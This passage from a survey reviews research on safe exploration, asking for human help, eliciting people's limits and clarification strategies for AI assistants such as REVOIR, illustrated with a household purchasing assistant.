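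SafeOpt and similar methods also work poorly for complicated behaviour, because the explicit set of safe options they keep becomes unmanageable when a system has more than a few settings to adjust. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm called SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it can fall back on at any time. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then falling back. If the total is within a fixed budget, it takes the action. If not, the cautious policy takes over.

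A household assistant's cautious policy might be to reorder only things the person has bought before. Suppose the person will put up with 10 points of annoyance a month and the assistant has already used 6. It can try an unfamiliar purchase if the worst plausible outcome adds 3 points, but not if it adds 5.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, and they tested it in simulations and on real hardware. The proof assumes that the designer knows how quickly the environment, the rewards and the costs can change, and that the cautious policy is safe. The budget limits only the expected total, so a single purchase can still annoy the person a great deal. The system also has to detect each cost as it occurs. If the person minds a purchase but doesn't say so, the running total is too low, and the assistant keeps exploring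 after the budget has run out.

### Why silence gives no warning

Now suppose the assistant gets no scores and learns only whether the person objected, and that the person always objects when they mind. If the assistant spends $10 and hears nothing, the limit is at least $10. But it can't be sure that spending even slightly more is safe, because a person with a limit of exactly $10 and a person with a limit of $90 would both have stayed silent.

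The assistant could accept a low probability of crossing the limit. If every whole-dollar limit from $10 to $100 is equally likely, an $11 purchase has only a 1 in 91 chance of crossing it. But if the assistant keeps raising the purchase price by a dollar until the person objects, it will cross the limits of 90 people out of 91. To keep the total chance of a crossing below 5%, it could spend no more than $14 on any purchase.

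A score avoids this problem because it falls before it reaches zero. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates the difference with a simple example where safety follows a straight line. If the system gets only safe-or-unsafe labels, every case between the observed safe and unsafe ones remains uncertain. Numerical scores, even noisy ones, let it extend the trend to cases it hasn't seen, which makes the uncertain region much smaller.

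Bennett and colleagues still prefer yes-or-no feedback because they consider it more natural for people to give. Their algorithm, SABRE, stays safe by asking about actions it hasn't taken. It keeps a list of all the safety rules that fit the answers so far and takes only actions that every rule on the list allows. Within those bounds, it seeks out situations where the rules differ on what is safe, then asks a person which actions would be safe there. Each answer eliminates some rules and may allow new actions. Similarly, a household assistant could find a $50 lamp, ask whether buying it would be all right, and wait for the answer before buying it.

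SABRE is certain, rather than just highly likely, to avoid unsafe actions while learning. This guarantee requires that the true safety rule is among the candidates, that every answer is correct, and that the system has a fallback that is always safe (a cleaning robot can stay still). The person has to answer questions about purchases that haven't happened, and the system's safety depends on how well they judge them.

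Graded answers can let an assistant increase its spending safely without a precise score. Suppose the person replies "fine", "fine, but near the top" or "too much", and starts saying "near the top" $15 below their limit. If they say just "fine" at $10, their limit is above $25, so $25 is safe. With a $60 limit, the assistant spends $10, $25, $40 and $55, hears "near the top", and stops. It makes four purchases without crossing the limit, whereas cautious search crossed the same limit three times. The person has to give four short ratings, and the assistant stops $5 below their limit, which seems worthwhile if a crossing costs them $30.

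The warning has to come early enough, though. If someone with a $50 limit doesn't say "near the top" until $45, they will say "fine" at $40, and the assistant will go on to the $55 purchase, which is $5 over. Politeness could have the same effect. Judging by Sommers and Bohns' phone experiments, an assistant probably can't rely on people to show reluctance unless it asks, and some will say "fine" when they mean "near the top".

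### Getting a margin from yes-or-no answers

Yes-or-no judgements can provide a graded signal if enough people answer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train language models. Several evaluators judge whether the same response is harmless, and the method assumes that the share who say yes rises smoothly with the margin. If the designer knows the shape of this curve, they can work out the margin from the share. On the standard logistic curve, 50% approval means a margin of 0, 73% means 1 and 88% means 2.

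The method deliberately underestimates the margin to allow for error, and no update to the model may use up more than half of the remaining margin. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version of the model tried during training stays within the constraints, including the slightly altered versions the method creates to find which direction to move in. The starting model must satisfy every constraint with room to spare.

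In an experiment with a small language model and simulated evaluators, no version of the safe method broke the safety constraint, while a competing method broke it in 43.5% of its training rounds. The safe method improved helpfulness less. It raised the model's score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the competing method reached 2.94. As with SOOPER, the constraint applies to an average, so a model that satisfies it can still produce a harmful response.

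A full run of 300 rounds would need about 79 million judgements of harmlessness, because each round used 1,024 responses with 256 simulated judgements of each. It would also need comparisons between pairs of responses. Halving the acceptable error multiplies the leading term of the theoretical bound by 256.

None of this would help much in finding one person's spending limit. The method relies on evaluators disagreeing more when a response is closer to the limit. If one person is asked 256 times about the same $50 purchase, they will probably give the same answer every time. The share of yes answers is then 0% or 100%, which doesn't show how far $50 is from their limit. An assistant could ask many people instead, but it would learn the typical limit rather than this person's.

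### Accepting some crossings

If a system has no safe action to start from, it can't avoid every violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) therefore try to keep the total violation small. They add up the amount by which each action exceeds its constraint and don't let safe actions cancel unsafe ones, so a purchase $10 under the limit doesn't offset one $10 over.

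Wei and colleagues' algorithm explores aggressively at the start. It makes optimistic estimates of how useful and safe an action is when it has little data on that action, and subtracts a penalty for any violation it expects. The penalty grows with each violation it observes, so the algorithm becomes more careful over time. Wei and colleagues argue that taking risks early makes most of the later period safer, because the system learns sooner which actions are acceptable.

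Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of episodes, and that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in K. Cautious search has much less total violation, but only because it assumes a single fixed limit and perfectly reliable reactions. In their setting, the costs are noisy and the system faces many different situations.

The violations are concentrated at the beginning. If they followed the √K curve exactly, half of a year's total would fall in the first three months. Someone who gave up on the assistant after a month would have experienced a large share of the mistakes and little of the benefit. The bound also holds only if each violation is limited in size, so it offers no protection against a single ruinous purchase.

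### Doing nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies the case in which a single action can do unlimited harm. In each round, the system either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always has a value of 0. Following the policy can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations. Its results may get worse as situations become less familiar, but no faster than a fixed rate.

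Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a system that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard learning algorithms do this because they begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut also prove that a cautious system can't always learn. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the system has no safe way to find out where acting would help, so it should abstain every time.

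Between these extremes, their algorithm defines a trusted region of fairly familiar situations and divides it into small cells. It acts within a cell until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains there. It never acts outside the trusted region. The region's radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 208 purchases to 65,000 would about double it.

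A household assistant of this kind might learn about groceries by trial and never book flights. It would still sometimes cross the person's limit on groceries, but the person could recover from those mistakes. The person's main loss would be the help the assistant didn't give, which Liaw and Plaut call "the price of caution". When the assistant abstains, it also learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted, so after ten years of not booking flights it would know no more about whether the person wanted it to.

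### Calling on a person

The system can also rely on someone to stop it before it does harm. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a learning system play Atari games for four hours and block its catastrophic actions. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were easy to recognise, this prevented all of them without slowing the system's learning. Saunders and colleagues calculated that the approach would need too much human labour to work in harder environments.

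According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robot-training systems that use human takeovers still generally burden the operator with watching the robot, deciding when to step in and working out the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a separate program that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a backup. For a household assistant, the closest equivalent to constant watching is a permission prompt before every purchase.

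Alternatively, the system can decide when it needs help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. The paper first shows that, in general, unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate, it can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups and makes the right action in each group independent of the others, so an agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most groups. Each guess carries little risk, but taking a 0.1% risk 5,000 times gives a more than 99% chance of catastrophe.

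If the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern, and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, both the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking can fall towards zero as the number of decisions grows. Plaut and colleagues show that this works for a single threshold, which is the household assistant's problem. Their algorithm divides the range into short intervals and asks the first time a case falls in each one. If many cases fall in an interval, the algorithm splits it in two and asks again where needed.

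However, the guarantee becomes useful only after many purchases. With one setting of the algorithm, and a risk that changes by at most 1 across the whole price range, 10,000 purchases would need at most 5,000 questions and add at most 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. At four purchases a week, reaching 10,000 would take 48 years. For a single year's 208 purchases, the bound on questions is higher than the number of purchases, so it doesn't rule out asking every time. Seven imagined questions were enough in the earlier example because the assistant chose the amounts itself and knew there was only one limit. The mentor algorithm asks only about purchases that come up, and its bound has to hold for any sequence of them.

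*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do useful work and can't undo their actions. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why such an agent needs help. One of two actions leads to high rewards and the other to low rewards, in both cases forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. With a mentor, the agent can eventually perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. But when situations have many relevant features, the bound on the number of questions grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions, T. It grows as T to the power of 3/4 with one feature and T to the power of 21/22 with ten.

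The result again depends on smoothness. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a system that compared spots only by size would misjudge the risk, and it would need a better way to tell which cases are alike. A spending limit may well have such a jump. Spending $61 instead of $60 might be a trivial annoyance, or it might overdraw the account. An assistant that compares purchases only by price would treat the two as nearly identical.

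Asking for help moves the burden to the mentor, who has to deal with each question when it comes up. Plaut and colleagues count the questions but don't assign a penalty to them, and they say it is unclear how to weigh their number against the agent's performance. They also compare the agent with the mentor rather than with a perfect decision-maker. If the mentor approves dangerous requests as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the agent can satisfy the guarantee and still be no safer than those testers.

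## Can people state their limits in advance?

A mentor who answers questions as they come up has to be available whenever the assistant is unsure. People could instead describe their limits before the assistant acts, by judging imagined actions, answering questions about difficult cases or writing rules. The assistant can then learn a limit without crossing it first, if what people say beforehand matches what they later mind.

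### Judging imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that lets a system learn about dangerous behaviour without carrying it out. The system first trains a simulator on recordings from its environment. It then uses the simulator to invent short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A neural network learns to predict the labels. This continues until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and the system doesn't act for real before then.

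Inventing the sequences with the highest value of information would be ideal but takes too much computation, so the system uses four substitutes: behaviour whose label it is most unsure about, behaviour it expects the person to like, behaviour it expects them to call unsafe, and behaviour unlike anything it has shown before. Showing people what it expects them to like catches serious mistakes. For example, a household assistant might be confident that someone would love a half-price bulk order of coffee, then find out that they have nowhere to store it.

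In a simple navigation game, the network learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which learned only from behaviour in the training environment, produced agents that failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues had deliberately placed the trap where agents using those methods would rarely reach it during training. The users were also simulated and labelled everything correctly. The system gathered the recordings for its simulator by acting at random, which could be unsafe, although one simulator can be reused for many later tasks.

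Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena to provide recordings for the simulator. Judging the invented clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, contractors drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

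The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error collected all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Overall, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. The only falls during its training happened when contractors made mistakes while making the recordings, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

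Rahtz and colleagues call those 170 hours of work extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness. The contractors had instructions to give negative scores near the edge, so the experiment shows that people can pass on a hazard they already know about, which is easier than predicting what they themselves would mind.

The method works best when danger develops gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant. The change is also almost instant when a purchase overdraws an account.

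Language models have since made the most expensive part, collecting 160 hours of recordings, unnecessary for many tasks. An assistant can show someone an imagined $50 lamp by describing it in a sentence, but it still has to choose its examples well. Rahtz and colleagues generated their first 500 clips from random actions, and only about 10 showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors gave simple labels instead of curves, the agent barely learned to collect a single apple.

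### Asking only about what would change the plan

An assistant may also need to know whether a person would mind a task's side effects, meaning changes the task didn't call for. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed that an agent treat every side effect it is unsure about as forbidden until the person allows it. Asking about all of them would be tedious, so the agent asks only about those that could change its plan.

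In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and the faster ones also require moving a box. To decide what to ask about, the robot first plans as if everything were allowed, which takes it over the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, which brings in the door and one of the boxes, and continues until no new side effects appear. A third box and another door appear in none of these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

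If the robot can ask the person only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the other questions it could have asked. Suppose a household assistant is replacing a dishwasher part. It can order from the usual shop and wait ten days. Opening an account with a new shop would be worth $12 more to the person, and accepting a used part $9 more, but the assistant doesn't know whether they would mind either and can ask about only one.

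| Question | Shortfall if only the account is fine | Shortfall if only the used part is fine | Shortfall if both are fine | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May I open an account?" | $0 | $9 | $0 | $9 |
| "May I buy a used part?" | $12 | $0 | $3 | $12 |

The assistant therefore asks about the account. This method needs no probabilities, which helps when the assistant knows nothing about the person. If it does know something, ignoring it can be wasteful. With a 10% chance that the account is fine and a 90% chance that the used part is fine, asking about the account has a value of information of $1.20, and asking about the used part has a value of $8.10.

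The 2018 method starts from a plan that the agent already knows is acceptable. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent has no such plan. The agent now uses probabilities and tries to find an acceptable plan, or show that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

Suppose a plumber can come today only if the assistant shares the door code and either pays a deposit or gives out the person's phone number. There is a 50% chance that sharing the code is fine and a 60% chance for each of the other two. Asking about the code first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out today's visit and no more questions are needed. Asking first about the request most likely to get a "yes" takes 2.24. These probabilities and averages come from an example in the paper. In simulations with up to 14 carpets,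 the method needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy.

Neither paper tested its method on people. Both assume that the person's answers are correct and that one answer reveals nothing about the others. The agent can also ask only about side effects that are in its model of the world. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that pushes a box over a rug because its model doesn't link this to a dirty rug. The robot therefore can't ask permission to dirty the rug, and one of the paper's remedies is for it to learn from the user's feedback.

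### Questions about edge cases

People often leave things out when they describe what they want, because they don't think of unusual cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to bring up such cases, a method they call generative active task elicitation. The model uses the conversation so far to generate a question meant to reveal as much as possible, such as whether it would be ethical for a starving person to steal bread that would otherwise go to waste.

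Li and colleagues registered their experiments in advance and recruited 388 people. Each person spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences in one of three areas:

- which online articles they would like to read
- when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread
- what a valid email address looks like

Some people answered questions from the model, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or requests to judge an example. Others wrote a description of their preferences, and in the article task some labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the model predicted their answers. The score was the improvement in the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and faster improvement scored higher.

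Open-ended questions did significantly better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for the bread question. After the full five minutes, the advantage of the model's questions wasn't always significant. The questions mostly helped the model learn sooner. Progress then levelled off, so a longer interview might not have been worth people's time.

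People generally found that answering questions took no more effort than writing a description, and often took less. Yes-or-no questions and examples saved the most effort. GPT-4, which is now more than three years old, asked the questions, so current models may well ask better ones.

Li and colleagues' formula for a good method counts the user's effort against it, but the experiments didn't require the model to weigh that effort or decide when to stop. The model asked questions until the five minutes were up.

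These results are encouraging for stated preferences, because what people said about some imagined cases helped predict what they said about new ones. But the new cases were also only described, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a real $50 charge.

People can contradict themselves even between descriptions. In the 2023 version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A household assistant could look for such gaps before relying on a rule. If someone sets a $30 limit, it could ask whether the limit still applies when the washing machine is leaking and a $45 valve would fix it. The 2023 version also found no sign that the model's questions had changed people's later judgements, a common worry about this kind of interview.

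### Rules that mostly said "ask"

A standing rule is supposed to save people from making the same decision repeatedly. Yan tested this in the study of a simulated assistant described earlier. Besides the people who decided on every action, 35 participants set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

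The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But they blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the user's request than case-by-case approval did, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants spent 129 seconds on decisions with rules, including the time to write them, and 142 seconds with case-by-case approval, a difference that could be due to chance.

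Even the drop in prompts had little to do with the rules, which removed only about two prompts per person. Five of the 18 actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically whatever the participant chose.

The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Before writing the rules, they had judged two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, they gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of these cases led to "ask" rules. This suggests that many categories were too broad. A rule against spending money would have stopped both the unrequested $25 lounge pass and the $35 airport ride that the user needed. In another 52 cases, participants had wanted the assistant to ask about both examples, and almost all of these cases also led to "ask" rules.

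The 16 "never" rules had more effect. Ten of them covered private information and blocked 20 unrequested actions and no requested ones, because none of the user's requests involved reading private data. The other six blocked 11 unrequested actions and 11 requested ones.

An "ask" rule shouldn't make protection worse, since it only sends the decision back to the person. The difference came from how people answered the prompts. Participants who had written rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who decided every case themselves. If the rule writers had also approved 40%, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the unrequested actions, almost the same share as case-by-case approval.

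It isn't clear why they approved so many. People may feel they have already done the careful part once they have written their rules, but Yan didn't test this. Seeing fewer prompts is a less likely explanation, because the group that had a model approve some actions saw about as many prompts and approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Part of the gap in approval rates comes from the "never" rules, which kept some actions from reaching a prompt. But that can't explain the overall result, which counts those actions as blocked.

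The design can't separate the effect of writing rules from the other differences between the groups, including when people made their decisions and which actions they saw. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random. Among the people assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. Nobody risked real money or privacy, which may have made all the groups more lenient.

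### When a stated limit is wrong

A common objection to relying on stated limits is that people misjudge how they will react, and that their answers depend on circumstances they weren't thinking about. Yan's study gives this some support. In total, participants who wrote rules were asked to approve 56 unrequested actions of a kind they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or they may have stopped reading carefully, as people with approval fatigue do.

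When people's words and actions differ, though, their words are sometimes the better guide, because people may go along with things they mind, as many probably did in Sommers and Bohns' phone experiments. Someone who says they would mind a $75 purchase and then lets one pass without comment may still have minded it.

Changing circumstances are harder to deal with. A person who allows $50 for household supplies may be thinking of detergent in an ordinary month, and may feel differently about a $50 doormat the week before rent is due. Defenders of stated limits can reply that the person can revise them, and that even a rough limit can prevent the first violation.

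How good this reply is depends on how quickly the assistant corrects its mistakes. Suppose 30 out of 100 people would mind the earlier $40 purchase. Assume also that anyone who minds will object at once, and that four in five people answer an imagined question correctly. An assistant that tries the purchase without asking crosses the limits of all 30. If it asks first and follows the answers, it crosses the limits of only six. Sparing the other 24 saves $720, or $620 after subtracting the $100 cost of asking everyone. But 14 people wrongly say that they would mind, and each of them loses $10 of help every time the assistant skips a purchase. Asking is therefore better overall only if the assistant corrects those 14 answers within about four purchases.

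If people who mind never object, the stated limit is worth far more. Without it, each of the 24 would lose $600 over 20 purchases, for a total of $14,400. The 14 mistaken refusals would cost $2,800 even if the assistant never corrected them.

The assistant could check whether a stated limit is too low by occasionally asking permission for something just above it. Yan suggests that when a user keeps approving similar requests, such as messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a narrower rule covering only those requests and let the user confirm it.

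For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the assistant goes ahead. This would take the user less effort than answering a prompt, but it treats silence as consent, so it protects only people who are looking at the screen and willing to object.

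## How do language-model assistants decide whether to ask, and when?

Rules and stated limits never cover everything, so an assistant must still decide during a task whether to ask or go ahead. Most assistants built on language models leave this to the model's general judgement. A few researchers have had the model estimate the value of asking a question and compare it with the value of acting at once. The most complete version is REVOIR, the system Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built around the cost function described earlier. It also estimates what the assistant would learn if it acted and the user corrected it.

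### Asking compared with acting and being corrected

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. They could mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. Before each reply, REVOIR does the following:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%.
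2. The model drafts an answer and five possible questions.
3. For each question, the model simulates the reply of a user with each of the five meanings. After each reply it revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores how well that answer would suit the user.
4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the model simulates the corrections in the same way.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if that has a higher value than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

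Leaving out the cost of reading the answer, the two values are:

Asking = expected value of acting after the reply − cost of the question and reply

Acting = expected value of acting now + chance of a correction × (expected value of acting after it − cost of the correction)

Suppose someone tells a household assistant to order more coffee. The assistant assigns a 70% probability to their wanting their usual beans and 30% to their wanting the decaf they bought last month. The right coffee is worth $10 to them, the wrong coffee is worth nothing, and a question costs $1.

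| If the order is wrong | Value of ordering now | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change it | $7.00 | $9.00 | Ask |
| The person changes it online, at a cost of $2 | $9.40 | $9.00 | Order |
| The person sends a parcel back, at a cost of $6 | $8.20 | $9.00 | Ask |
| The person could change it for $2, but only half of people bother | $8.20 | $9.00 | Ask |

If the person always corrects a wrong order, asking first costs $1, while ordering first carries a 30% chance of having to pay for a correction. The assistant should order first if a correction costs less than about $3.33.

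REVOIR doesn't distinguish the second row from the last. It sets the chance of a correction at 100% minus the weight of the most likely meaning, which makes it 30% here. This assumes that people always correct the assistant when it is wrong. If a correction costs $2, ordering first is better only if more than 83% of the people who get the wrong coffee say so.

### Fewer questions, but more corrections

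Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on a set of ambiguous factual questions. A second language model played a user with one particular meaning in mind and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The conversation ended after the first answer in one version of the test, while in the other the user could correct an unsatisfactory answer up to five times.

The comparison included a variant of REVOIR that chooses questions by information gain instead of value of information. The two measures are the same when the reward is the logarithm of the weight given to the user's true meaning. A third method asks until its certainty passes a fixed threshold, and a fourth, ReAct, is a common way of prompting agents to reason in words before each action.

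These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. REVOIR and the information-gain variant had the same allowance for message length.

| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Answer score | Questions plus corrections when the user can correct | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.54 | 1.73 + 1.34 = 3.07 | 0.56 |
| Information-gain variant | 5.32 | 0.54 | 5.66 + 1.25 = 6.91 | 0.58 |
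| Certainty threshold | 3.86 | 0.52 | 9.91 + 1.95 = 11.86 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.54 | 4.45 + 0.64 = 5.09 | 0.57 |

The scores are close together because the scale is narrow. An agent that answered without asking anything scored 0.49, and one that knew the right answer but put it in its own words scored only 0.62. The number of clarifications (questions plus corrections) varied much more. REVOIR was the only method whose total number of clarifications fell when users could correct it.

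REVOIR's total fell at six of the seven message-length allowances that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried. At the smallest, it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. They also used this allowance for their main comparisons with larger models.

A lower total isn't necessarily a lighter burden either. In the table, REVOIR asked 2.22 fewer questions per conversation when users could correct it, and they corrected it 1.34 times. If we ignore the slight improvement in its answers, allowing corrections helps the user only if making one is less of a burden than answering about 1.7 questions. That seems likely when the assistant has written a paragraph about the wrong film, but not when it has sent the wrong parcel.

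The test's cost function did not capture this difference. It counted words and assigned no penalty to a message within the allowance, however badly a short question interrupted the user. For a wrong answer, it counted only the words involved in reading and correcting it. REVOIR can use other cost functions, but these results don't show how it would behave when wrong actions do real harm.

Some of the other methods are better when clarifications place almost no burden on the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate that REVOIR gives the best balance when the burden of a clarification exceeds 0.8% of the value of a perfect answer, or 0.2% when users can correct it. With the larger model GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain variant and the certainty threshold came close to REVOIR's scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

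### What more reasoning did

When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct, the model asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low, although longer reasoning might be expected to help it spot ambiguity and ask more. Its answers also did not improve steadily with more effort. They think the model spent the extra effort on writing a better answer to the question as it had understood it. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment measured only how much the model reasoned, not what it reasoned about.

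When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question directly, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise length as long as the answer stayed on topic. Covering every meaning is a sensible alternative to a clarifying question when the user can skim a list, but not when the assistant has to choose one option, such as which coffee to order.

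### Two questions instead of twenty-two

The second test was closer to household help. An agent prepared meals in a text-based simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score was the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfied. These results are for users unlike any the methods had seen before:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
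|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompting | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

For users whose profiles the methods had already seen, REVOIR reached 58.8% and the fine-tuned model 44.1%. REVOIR therefore led by 13 to 15 percentage points with about a fifth as many questions, even though it had no training for the task and had to ask everything before it started cooking. The other methods could ask as they went.

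Much of this advantage probably comes from how REVOIR represents preferences. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule for deciding whether to ask, but weighed complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences and asked a similar number of questions, so it did no better than ordinary prompting. Comparing the value of asking with the value of acting helps only if the assistant's guesses are reasonably good.

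REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that one more would bring almost no benefit, yet an agent given all the preferences did about 10 points better. The penalty for asking can't explain why it stopped, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. REVOIR may have had the same problem as the couple with the $40 purchase, where neither answer was useful without the other. It looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation.

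### How lifelike are the simulated users?

Nobody has yet tested REVOIR with people asking about their own affairs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked how closely the simulated user in the first test matched human judgement. Volunteers from their university read logged conversations, along with what the user was supposed to have meant, and decided whether the last answer would have satisfied the user. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations.

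The volunteers would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. The simulated user was too strict in some of those 10 cases, but in six the answer looked satisfactory even though it conflicted with the intended meaning. Real users would probably miss some wrong answers. Other users would notice but not bother to reply, which this check could not measure. Both effects would make acting first look better in simulation than it is in practice.

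Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the methods with a simulated user who sometimes brushed questions off with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's scores held up even when the user did this 90% of the time, while ReAct's got worse. The tests didn't include a polite "yes" from someone who minds, which is harder to recognise than a brush-off because it looks like a real answer.

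### A simpler version

Dong and colleagues tested a simpler method that uses their formula for the value of information, described earlier. To fill in the formula, the model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and simulates the answers to a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The method doesn't consider corrections, because the conversation ends when the assistant acts.

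They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the guessing games, naming the right animal earned 1 point and making the right diagnosis earned 10, to see whether the method would put more effort into the diagnosis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and question cost, the method matched or beat the best alternative. The alternatives included methods that asked questions until the model's confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold.

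Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune. The designer still has to decide how much to penalize each question and how much to value each outcome, and these choices determine when the assistant stops asking. A designer can make them by thinking about the user, but can't set a confidence threshold such as 90% that way, and the right threshold changes whenever the stakes do.

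### When an answer comes too late

REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues both decide whether to ask before the assistant commits to anything. An agent on a long task may not notice that it lacks information until it has taken dozens of actions, and by then part of the work may depend on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer still helps at different stages of a task.

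They took tasks from three sets of tests for agents and removed one piece of information from each. There were four types:

- the goal, meaning what the user wants produced
- an input, such as which data source to use
- a constraint, such as a rule or a threshold
- context, meaning background knowledge

They then supplied the missing information partway through, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent took when it had full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed the gap. The experiment tested up to four models on each of 84 task variants, in more than 6,000 runs.

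The table shows the percentage of cases (one model on one task) in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairing code.

| Test and missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
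| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

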